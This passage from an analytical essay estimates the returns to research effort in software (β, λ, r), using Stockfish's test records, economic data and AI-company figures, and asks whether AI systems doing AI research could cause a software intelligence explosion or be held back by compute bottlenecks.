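The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this gain, measured logarithmically. At 10^16 operations, the total gain may have been only 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the roughly 32-fold improvement from ten years of Moore's law. For small models, hardware may therefore have improved faster than algorithms.

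The figures are very uncertain. The models had at most 29 million parameters, so the largest training runs used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, and the extrapolation covers a factor of tens of thousands. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% can put the total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the same fitted loss at 10^16 operations. Researchers have also spent far more effort learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might do less badly at large scale. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

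Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that the estimate of 22,000 may be about ten times too high, because models with better algorithms also tended to have more compute, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically.

### Apparent progress without new ideas

When gains depend on scale, measured A can keep rising after invention has stopped. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and need about half as much training compute as an ordinary transformer. Suppose that developers adopt this design once and then only train ever larger models. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2.

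Both measurements are correct, but a forecaster who sees only the first would conclude that engineers are making new discoveries every year. The training compute of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, which may explain much of the steady rise in A that earlier studies attributed to new algorithms. If compute stopped growing, that part of the rise would stop too, no matter how many engineers kept working.

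Engineers may miss a new method that does well only at large scale, because it can look useless in a small experiment. A laboratory may therefore need a lot of experimental compute to discover that the method works.

### When the factors can be multiplied

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues agree that multiplying A by T is the wrong model for AI so far. They describe an extreme alternative:

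capability = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 then does not increase capability until T rises as well, whereas in the simple product it would increase capability tenfold.

They also suggest another explanation for the results, similar to Christiano's idea of adaptation. Researchers may have developed algorithms that suit large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found better algorithms for small models instead. In that case, the historical bias towards scale is weak evidence of what researchers could do with fixed compute. The data can't settle this, because training compute grew throughout the period. A contest to train the best model on the same small compute budget each year would be a better test.

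A single factor may still be good enough for some purposes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up with the leaders, uses one rate of algorithmic progress for everyone. It argues that letting the gain grow with compute wouldn't change its results.

The simple product becomes less accurate as compute moves further from the level at which A was measured. If the advantage of a new design grows as T^0.39, a value of A measured at one scale is too low by a factor of about 2.5 at ten times the compute, and by a factor of more than 200 at a million times. So multiplying is a reasonable approximation over a few doublings. Over longer ranges, each design needs its own curve of performance against compute, and a better design can raise the curve or make it steeper. The general form P = f(C, D) allows for this, unlike a function of A × C alone.

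The choice also affects any estimate of what engineers achieve per hour. In the invented chess example, the same programming work produced two doublings of efficiency when measured by the first match and twelve when measured by the second. Dividing the number of doublings by the hours worked would therefore give rates of progress that differ by a factor of six.

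## Estimating the returns to engineering effort from Stockfish's records

To fit the law of idea production to a program, we need to know how its efficiency changed over time and how much work went into it. Few software projects have records of both. Stockfish does, because its developers have tested proposed changes since 2013 on Fishtest, a public platform that spreads the test games over volunteers' computers. Erdil and colleagues used these records to estimate β and λ. Their study comes close to what Yudkowsky suggested for chess in 2013, although it measures effort in tests rather than hours.

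### Turning ratings and tests into A and I

From time to time the developers play the current version of Stockfish against an older release. The Chess Programming Wiki describes the matches of August 2020, which ran to 40,000 games. In the single-core matches, each side had 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. Erdil and colleagues obtained 255 dated values of A from the project's published ratings. If a version leads the reference version by ΔE points, they set

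A = e^(ΔE/142.987)

Since 142.987 × ln 2 is 99.1, a lead of 99 points counts as one doubling of efficiency and a lead of 198 as two.

The constant comes from a Stockfish wiki passage that *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023) reproduces. In tests at the 60-second limit, speed-ups of 4%, 8% and 16% added about 5, 12 and 21 points, each with an error of about 2.6 points either way. The wiki summarises this as 1.43 points per 1% speed-up. The 99 points per doubling is therefore an extrapolation from speed-ups of at most 16%.

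Erdil and colleagues measured research effort (*I*) by counting the tests that Fishtest completed each day. In each test, a version of Stockfish with a proposed change plays the current version until the results are clear enough to accept or reject the change. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200810-0529* (2020) records the testing of a newly trained neural network. In fast games it won 2,071, lost 1,920 and drew 11,425, an improvement of about 3 Elo points. It then passed a second test of 29,792 slower games with a gain of about 2 points. At Fishtest's usual time limits, the second test used nearly twelve times as much computing as the first, but each counts as one test.

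### Allowing for luck and for jumps

The law describes smooth growth, but Stockfish's measured efficiency fluctuates from match to match and makes one large jump. A statistician has to assume how much of this variation is luck before judging whether a slow year means that progress got harder.

Erdil and colleagues measure time by how much effective effort, I^λ, has accumulated. A month with twice the usual effective effort therefore has about the same range of possible outcomes as two ordinary months. On average, A^β rises in proportion to accumulated effective effort, as in the law, but the actual rise varies randomly around that average.

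Modellers usually draw the random amount from a bell curve, in which a step ten times the normal size practically never happens. But Stockfish improved far more than usual when it switched to a neural network in August 2020. In a test of 60,000 games, the network gained more than 80 points over the old hand-written formula (Stockfish, *Introducing NNUE evaluation*). Stockfish 12, released that September, was about 130 points stronger than Stockfish 11 (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). Under the conversion formula, a gain of 130 points multiplies A by 2.5.

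With a bell curve, fitting such a jump would mean greatly overestimating how erratic ordinary progress is, or distorting β and λ. Erdil and colleagues therefore used stable distributions, a family that includes the bell curve but also distributions with much more frequent extreme values. One parameter sets how common large jumps are. They chose versions that allow only upward jumps, since developers can reject a change that makes the engine much worse. Even so, jumps like the one in 2020 are uncommon in simulations of the fitted model.

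### The estimates

They then looked for the parameter values that made the observed history most probable. They estimated the standard errors by refitting the model 100 times to resampled data.

| Parameter | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| r = λ/β | 0.825 | 0.15 |

By these figures, running twice as many tests at the same time makes A grow 31% faster, because 2^0.392 is 1.31. Each doubling of A cuts the growth from a given effort by 28%. The 95% range for r, roughly 0.53 to 1.12, includes the threshold of 1.

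Erdil and colleagues also checked whether the number of tests affects progress. If it doesn't, λ is 0 and A grows at a rate that doesn't depend on effort. In that case, letting λ vary would improve the fit by at least this much only about four times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.004).

As a second check, they fitted both versions of the model to the first 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. The version with a free λ did better by 2.79 nats, meaning that it gave the later data a probability about 16 times (e^2.79) as high. Spread over about 51 data points, the advantage is less than 6% per point.

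The second check also depends on where they split the data. They split it at 80% so that the first part included the 2020 jump. With an earlier split, both fitted versions would have given large jumps almost no probability, and the comparison would have depended mainly on which version gave them slightly more.

The standard errors may be too small. In the table, λ is about five standard errors above 0, which would normally correspond to a p-value of around one in a million, whereas a p-value of 0.004 corresponds to just under three standard errors. Erdil and colleagues also describe several ways for randomness to enter the law and say that the choice substantially affects the estimates, but they report chess results for only one.

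### Why dividing the growth rates gives 2.4

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of effort. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, which gives 0.55/0.23 = 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

This shortcut works only if A's growth rate has settled down. According to the law, the growth rate itself changes at the rate

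λ × (growth rate of I) − β × (growth rate of A)

If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the ratio of its growth rate to that of effort equals λ/β. For Stockfish, the fitted values give 0.392 × 0.23 − 0.476 × 0.55 = −0.17, which means that efficiency growth was slowing by about 17% a year, towards a long-run rate of 0.825 × 23%, or 19%. Much of the 55% growth in efficiency came from improvements that were easy because Stockfish was still far from its present strength, but dividing 55% by the 23% growth in effort attributes them to the increase in effort. By this method, a team that never grows but still makes some progress would appear to have infinite returns.

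### How the conversion from Elo affects r

The estimate of r also depends heavily on the figure of 99 points per doubling of speed. Suppose a doubling is worth more than that, so that the true efficiency is A^s, with s below 1. Substituting this into the law leaves λ unchanged but replaces β with β/s, so r becomes s × r. If a doubling is worth twice as many points, s is 1/2 and r is half as large.

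Earlier tests of Stockfish suggest several other values. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, for example, the 631 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 were equivalent to five doublings of compute, or 126 points per doubling. The conversion formula would give 6.4 doublings for the same 631 points. The table gives the value of r that each figure implies, without refitting the model.

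| Measurement | Elo points per doubling | r |
|---|---|---|
| Small speed-ups in fast games | 146 | 0.56 |
| Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13 | 126 | 0.65 |
| Small speed-ups in slow games (Erdil and colleagues' choice) | 99 | 0.825 |
| Eight times the thinking time | 73 | 1.12 |

The figure for slow games comes from the conditions closest to those of the rating matches. But the gains in those matches add up to several doublings of efficiency, and nobody knows whether the effect of a 16% speed-up can be extrapolated to a 3,000% speed-up. If a doubling is worth less than 82 points, r is above 1. At the 24 points that hippke measured for Stockfish 8 at its fastest, r would be 3.4. The standard error of 0.15 excludes this uncertainty, because the model treats the number of points per doubling as known.

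### American productivity

Chess data can at least separate β from λ, because the number of tests didn't simply rise in step with efficiency. Economic data are usually less helpful. Erdil and colleagues refitted the law to US figures for 1948 to 2014, compiled by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Here A is total-factor productivity, which grew by 1.41% a year, while the number of researchers grew by 5.15%. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of higher education.

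Productivity and the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. To separate the effect of extra researchers from the effect of rising difficulty, we would need years in which one changed without the other, and there were hardly any. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations by 1 − ρ². Here that reduces 67 years to 67 × (1 − 0.974²), or about 3.

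The separate estimates of β and λ are therefore imprecise. β is 5.42 with a standard error of 2.51, and λ is 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. In 6 of 100 refits λ was negative, which would mean that hiring researchers slows progress. The estimate of their ratio, r, is much more precise. Across the other 94 refits, the median r is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056. Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32 by assuming that λ is 1.

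However, the ratio is meaningful only if researchers influence productivity, and the data are weak evidence that they do. The test of λ = 0 that gave p ≈ 0.004 for Stockfish gives 0.13 here. Most people would still believe in the influence, since it would be strange if research had no effect on productivity, but the estimate then depends on that belief as well as on the data. The count of researchers may also be at fault, since a graduate in 1949 was not the same kind of worker as one in 2014.

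### Four other kinds of software

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers in each field.

| Field | Time for A to double | Median r | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
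| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

One number cannot determine the law's three unknown constants, so they used Bayesian inference. This method starts with a prior, a range of values that seem plausible before seeing the data, and gives more weight to those that make the observed growth likely. Their prior for r was wide, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5.

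A single growth rate narrows this range so much because the prior makes steady exponential growth in both effort and efficiency the typical case. Under such growth, r equals the ratio of the growth rates, and the medians for vision and reinforcement learning almost match that ratio. These estimates therefore rely on much the same assumption that gave the wrong answer for Stockfish, and one data point is not enough to check it.

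The growth rates vary in quality. Erdil and colleagues derived the figure for SAT solvers from a statement in Fichte and colleagues' abstract, that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware, and the two-year doubling time of Moore's law, not from measured speed-ups. But about half of the gain in Fichte and colleagues' experiment came from combining new solvers with new hardware, so neither has a separate rate of progress. SAT solving is also the only one of the four fields whose interval lies entirely above 1.

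The variable A also means different things in different fields. In computer vision it measures how much compute developers need for training, and in reinforcement learning it measures how many attempts a system needs to learn a task. Epoch AI, where Erdil and colleagues worked, points out that neither measures the efficiency of a finished program, so the threshold at r = 1 doesn't have the same significance in every field. Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight than the other four.

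Forecasters have used the results with fewer reservations. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, summarises them as returns "on the order of 1.25" and uses this as its default for software, though it allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the parameter it derives from that figure. The most reliable estimate, the one for chess, is a third lower than 1.25.

### Later estimates for AI research

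*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) repeated the Bayesian calculation for computer vision and reinforcement learning and added language models, but did not return to chess. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies entirely above 1.

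The average λ across the three fields is 1.40. Taken literally, this value means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, so researchers would help each other more than they duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio is still about right. The contrast with chess, where λ is 0.39, may be due more to the data than to differences between the two kinds of research.

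Counting published papers or their authors also leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields. Language models use residual connections, a technique for training deep networks that owes much to work on computer vision, but a count of papers on language wouldn't include that work. A broader count would include too much, because most papers on vision contribute nothing to language models. The choice between a narrow and a broad count matters most in young fields. A narrow specialism can grow much faster than the field around it because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in measured effort lowers the estimate of r.

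Ho and Whitfill tried to avoid the problem by looking at inputs within one company. From 2022 to 2025, they estimate, OpenAI's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models tripled every year. They gave compute a weight of about two-thirds, its estimated share of research spending. In continuous growth rates,

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

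This estimate leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outside researchers. Including those researchers would probably raise r, since academic research has grown more slowly. Like the earlier calculation, this one divides one growth rate by another, and Ho and Whitfill describe the evidence that efficiency grew at a constant rate as quite weak.

Chan and colleagues add that gains that depend on scale, like those Gundlach and colleagues found, may have inflated such estimates, so r would be lower with fixed compute. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, so the true value could be higher.

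### What a count of tests measures

The Stockfish estimate avoids some of these problems. Its measures of effort and efficiency cover the same program, and both come from detailed records. But the number of tests per day depends on both how many computers volunteers lend and how many ideas programmers have. If volunteers doubled the number of machines and the programmers carried on as before, a backlog of tests would clear faster and measured effort would rise. λ is therefore the return on testing, which combines human work and computing.

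Suppose, for example, that the number of tests that matter for progress grows as the square root of programmers' hours times the square root of computing power. The exponent on hours alone is then half of λ, or about 0.2, and the returns to extra hours with fixed computing power are 0.41 instead of 0.825. Ho and Whitfill make the same adjustment for AI companies. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, the returns to extra people alone are a third of r. The weights for Stockfish are unknown because nobody has recorded the programmers' hours.

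Data from AI companies haven't settled how easily labour can replace compute in research either. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) studied four leading companies from 2014 to 2024. In its basic model, the companies could easily replace research compute with labour. When it allowed for experiments needing more compute as the largest AI models grow, labour could hardly replace compute.

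The test count also misses some of the work behind Stockfish's largest jump. The jump came from a type of neural network that programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, had developed before others adapted it for Stockfish. Training the network also took computing that Fishtest didn't count as tests. Because the count leaves out this work, the jump can only appear in the model as extraordinary luck.

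The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, since effort might rise because progress looks likely. *Stockfish NNUE*, an encyclopedia entry on the neural version, says that more people joined in testing and training in the summer of 2020, when the neural version's strength was rising rapidly. The estimate of λ is too high if people generally work more when improvements are easy to find, and too low if they work more when the project gets stuck. Erdil and colleagues accept that this could overturn their finding that effort matters.

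Economists deal with this problem by looking for an instrument, which changes effort but has no other influence on progress. For Stockfish, it could be a company lending Fishtest a thousand processors for a month because they were idle. Promising ideas could not have caused this extra testing, even if progress sped up afterwards. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument but found none with enough data. The project could also create one by randomly varying the available computing power, much as Ho and Whitfill propose to assign random compute budgets to AI researchers.

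A simpler test needs no new experiment, because the developers have continued to release new versions. They report a gain of up to 20 points for version 17.1 over its predecessor. With β and λ fixed at their 2024 values, the model should predict later progress from later test counts better than a line through the old ratings does. This test also prevents anyone from choosing a split of the data that favours the model.

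Even a successful prediction would leave out the designers' ability, Q in the schematic version of Yudkowsky's proposal. The model includes this ability in θ, which it holds constant. Suppose Stockfish's programmers became 5% more effective each year, through experience or better tools. This would have offset part of the rising difficulty, so the fitted β would be too low. With A growing at 55% a year, the correct β would be about 0.476 + 0.05/0.55 = 0.57, and r would fall to 0.69. The records are not enough to tell whether this happened.

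## When AI systems supply the research effort

Stockfish can't program, so a stronger version doesn't help anyone write the next one. The project runs more tests only when more people or computers join it. In Good's argument, the machine being improved also does the research, so research effort depends on A itself.

### The feedback equation

Suppose AI systems do all the research on their own software and run on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then A × K, where K is the compute that runs them. Substituting this for I in the law of idea production gives

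(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) (A × K)^λ = θ K^λ A^(λ−β)

A higher A makes further improvement harder but also supplies more researchers. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate of A rises as A rises, which produces hyperbolic growth. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls and A eventually follows a power law. If r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially. The 36-month calculation, in its continuous form, is the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0.

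The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between them determines how quickly. If A starts out growing at rate g, it reaches infinity after 1/((λ − β)g) years. For example, g is 1.1 for software whose efficiency would triple in a year at its initial pace. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, A reaches infinity in 4.5 years. With λ = 0.15 and β = 0.1, r is still 1.5, but A takes 18 years. A forecaster can't use steady past growth to decide which of these to expect, because it doesn't separate λ from β.

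The Stockfish estimates, which came from test counts and ratings, illustrate the case where r is below 1. With λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, the growth rate varies as A^(−0.084), so each doubling of A cuts it by about 6%. Ten doublings would cut the growth rate by 44%, compared with 96% if research effort stayed constant.

The feedback makes a large difference even below the threshold. Suppose AI systems take over and immediately supply ten times as much effort as people did. The growth rate jumps by a factor of 10^0.392, or about 2.5, and then falls by 6% with each doubling of A. Growth would return to its old rate only after A had improved about 46,000-fold.

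These numbers come from volunteers testing a chess engine, and nobody has shown that AI research has the same λ and β. The estimates are uncertain even for chess. At the top of the 95% range for r, with β unchanged, each doubling would raise the growth rate by 4% instead of cutting it.

Ho and Whitfill point out that the step from A to the number of researchers holds exactly if A measures how efficiently a finished AI system runs. If A measures the efficiency of training, as most data on AI do, the step requires the effective number of researchers to rise in proportion to effective training compute. Better training makes each researcher more capable, which may help research more or less than extra copies would. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore gives improvements in running efficiency and training efficiency separate roles.

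### Experiments as a second input

AI researchers also have to test their ideas, for example by training a small model with a new method and checking whether it learns faster. This takes compute, and more thinking may not replace it. Economists often describe two such inputs with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, σ:

I = [γ E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here E is compute for experiments, L is the labour of human and AI researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^γ L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb-Douglas.

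The table shows how research effort rises with labour if compute for experiments stays fixed and γ is one half. Effort, labour and compute all start at 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the term containing L shrinks towards zero as L grows, so effort approaches a cap of γ^(−σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level. With σ = 0.7, raising γ, the weight on compute, from one half to two-thirds lowers the cap from 5 to 2.6. If λ is below 1, progress speeds up by a smaller factor than effort increases. With λ = 0.5, five times the effort makes A grow only 2.2 times as fast.

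*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu's study of four AI companies, works out what this means for the feedback. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, the exponent on labour shrinks, so the condition becomes (1 − γ) × r > 1. If σ is below 1, effort levels off and growth then slows as A^(−β), whatever the value of r, unless β is negative. But if β were negative, a constant number of human researchers would also eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

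### Estimates of σ from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies react to prices. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using four times as much compute per employee, its σ is 2, because 2² is 4. σ is 0 if the company can't change its mix of compute and employees at all. The method works only if companies choose the cheapest mix for the research they want to do.

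The data were 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, σ, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour could replace compute easily.

Then they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments at the scale of the company's largest models. These experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than chip prices fell. The new estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

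The specifications therefore disagree about σ, which the study set out to measure. Adding the size of the companies' models to the regression changed σ a great deal, which shouldn't have happened if the version with raw compute were right. However, the version with large experiments relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one-third of training compute in every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption. If the true ratio was constant but not one-third, the result would be unaffected, because the regression uses logarithms, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort it.

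The higher estimate is also less reliable than its standard error suggests, because it fell to 0.89 when compute prices were calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call this result qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, while the original estimate was above 1. The difference may take a long time to matter in practice, since a σ of 0.89 with equal weights allows effort to rise roughly 300-fold.

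### How tight the cap might be

An Epoch AI article had earlier taken a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing and concluded that, at this value, an acceleration from software alone would die out before efficiency had grown tenfold. Tom Davidson's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), reports that estimates from the wider economy imply caps of between about 2 and 100, and gives several reasons to doubt that they apply to AI.

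Many of the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. The estimates also measure the number of workers and don't account for workers being smarter or faster. Long-run estimates tend to be higher than short-run ones, possibly because companies need time to find methods that suit a new mix of inputs, but fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within weeks.

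Davidson also argues that the number of experiments can grow, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. A sceptic can answer that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't increase the number of those, because they improve the experiments and the largest models equally. Davidson replies that the number of these large experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, since the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

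This is a good argument against a σ near zero, but Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from methods that save more compute at larger scale. If they are right, bigger training runs could have raised the measured A even as large experiments became scarcer.

Davidson also argues that a cap below a tenfold speed-up is implausible, because unlimited superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. He grants that a sceptic could simply accept a lower cap. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* guessed that abundant AI labour would make progress between 2 and 20 times as fast, though they stressed their uncertainty. Part of that range is below what Davidson considers plausible.

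His last reason is that AI may improve by several routes, such as small experiments or better tools around an existing model, and only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. A σ estimated from factory data, by contrast, describes a process that needs every input.

Davidson concludes that σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, so compute would constrain progress only in the later stages. He thinks the exact value within this range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. By the formula, however, a thousand times the labour yields 10 times the effort if σ is 0.83 and 32 times if it is 1. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware.

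Neither side's formula includes calendar time. Ho and Whitfill object that Jones's law predicts almost instant progress if the number of AI researchers rises fast enough, whereas even an infinite number of excellent researchers couldn't finish in five minutes. They would have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Philip Trammell, an economist, has proposed a version of the law in which the current level of software limits what extra effort can achieve at once, but this version is harder to estimate.

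### Estimates of r for AI research

Davidson and Daniel Eth argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could be strong enough. Their report assumed σ = 1, and Davidson describes the returns under that assumption as "comfortably good enough". Ho and Whitfill reach the opposite result with the same σ. They give compute a weight of two-thirds, which puts all their central estimates for AI below the threshold.

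What r has to exceed therefore depends on what happens to experiments when software improves:

| Experiments | Condition for lasting acceleration |
|---|---|
| Useful experiments become cheaper in proportion to A | r above 1 |
| Number fixed, σ above 1 | r above 1 |
| Number fixed, σ = 1, weight of two-thirds | r above 3 |
| Number fixed, σ below 1 | Impossible if β is positive |

The top row follows from Davidson's point about experiments needing less computing power. If labour and experiments both grow in proportion to A, total effort does too, whatever the value of σ.

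Estimates of r also depend on how fast software has improved, and published figures differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them. Using Ho and Whitfill's figures for the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute, the shortcut of dividing growth rates gives:

| Measure of progress | Annual gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Main training run, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
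| Main training run, earlier estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages, highest estimate | 10-fold | 2.0 |

*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the highest figure. It argues that earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. It adds that they ignored improvements that depend on scale, and that accounting for those would lower the likelihood. The shortcut is risky in any case, since it overstated r almost threefold for Stockfish.

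An r above 1 doesn't determine how far an explosion would go. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate the feedback with compute for experiments held constant and AI labour proportional to the level of software. They guess there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress, at recent rates, into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. These figures are judgements informed by a model, since the inputs that matter most are the ones just described.

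### Whether the current feedback sustains itself

People still do much of AI research, so effort doesn't yet rise in proportion to A. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many tests of AI systems, and multiply three quantities:

r × (proportional gain in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of ln A)

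If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates without extra human labour or compute. Here r is taken to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third quantity is 6.5, so each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. With these values, the product exceeds 1 if each ECI point increases research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The estimate of the current value compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that the older model gave researchers no measurable help. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. The product is then about 0.56, roughly half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

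Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true product even lower. Researchers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and speeding up some tasks doesn't speed up the whole project by as much. The survey also comes from the documentation of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't quite match the 16-point difference.

Other uncertainties could push the product above 1. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year and effort threefold, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the current 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last 8 points, the gain for the recent models would be 19% per point, above even the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, though they have no data on how fast.

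They also describe a way to calculate this gain from company accounts. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the gain per ECI point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by the percentage increase in copies that would be worth as much as one point. Older data put that increase at 15–30%. At 30%, AI researchers would have to account for about half of all research spending to reach the threshold. At 15%, spending the entire research budget on them would still fall just short. No company has published the share it spends on running AI researchers.

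In METR (2026), a short note on the work, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The calculation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for judging whether such an acceleration is happening now.

The feedback could also start and then stop. Suppose a model's training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the compute it needs to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Hardware could also drive acceleration. If better AI brings in more revenue, companies can buy more chips, which adds a feedback loop that the software-only threshold leaves out.

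### The laboratories' own figures

Most evidence on how much AI already contributes comes from the companies that sell AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a change from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that report, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding agent, and code output per person has risen eightfold.

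These figures measure code output, but the law of idea production takes research effort as its input. Suppose programming takes up half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast. The researcher then finishes a project only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Some of the extra code may also be less valuable than the code people wrote when programming was slower.

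Anthropic has also compared the decisions that Claude and human researchers made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison is closer to measuring research ability, but making better decisions more often doesn't translate directly into faster progress.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Both figures measure inputs, so they show how much AI labour the researchers use but are weak evidence of what they get for it. A company could spend more on agents because they have become better or because it is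 trying them out.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report compute as a share of all research spending, which their accountants could easily calculate. This share should rise as AI systems replace human labour. But the share alone would not separate the cost of running AI researchers from the cost of experiments, and σ concerns the balance between those two.

### Experiments on labour and compute

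A laboratory could measure σ by giving similar research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Ho and Whitfill propose such trials with compute budgets, and Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomised labour and compute among the data they wanted, and called the experiment expensive. They suggested using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

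A large change in labour makes σ much easier to estimate than a small one. With equal weights, doubling labour raises effort 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5, 1.41-fold if σ is 1 and 1.46-fold if σ is 2. No manager could guess accurately enough to tell these apart, and a trial would need very precise measurements. Multiplying labour by a hundred raises effort about 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold for the same values of σ. Only AI labour makes a change of that size affordable, but the trial's result would then also depend on whether the AI systems can do the same work as people.

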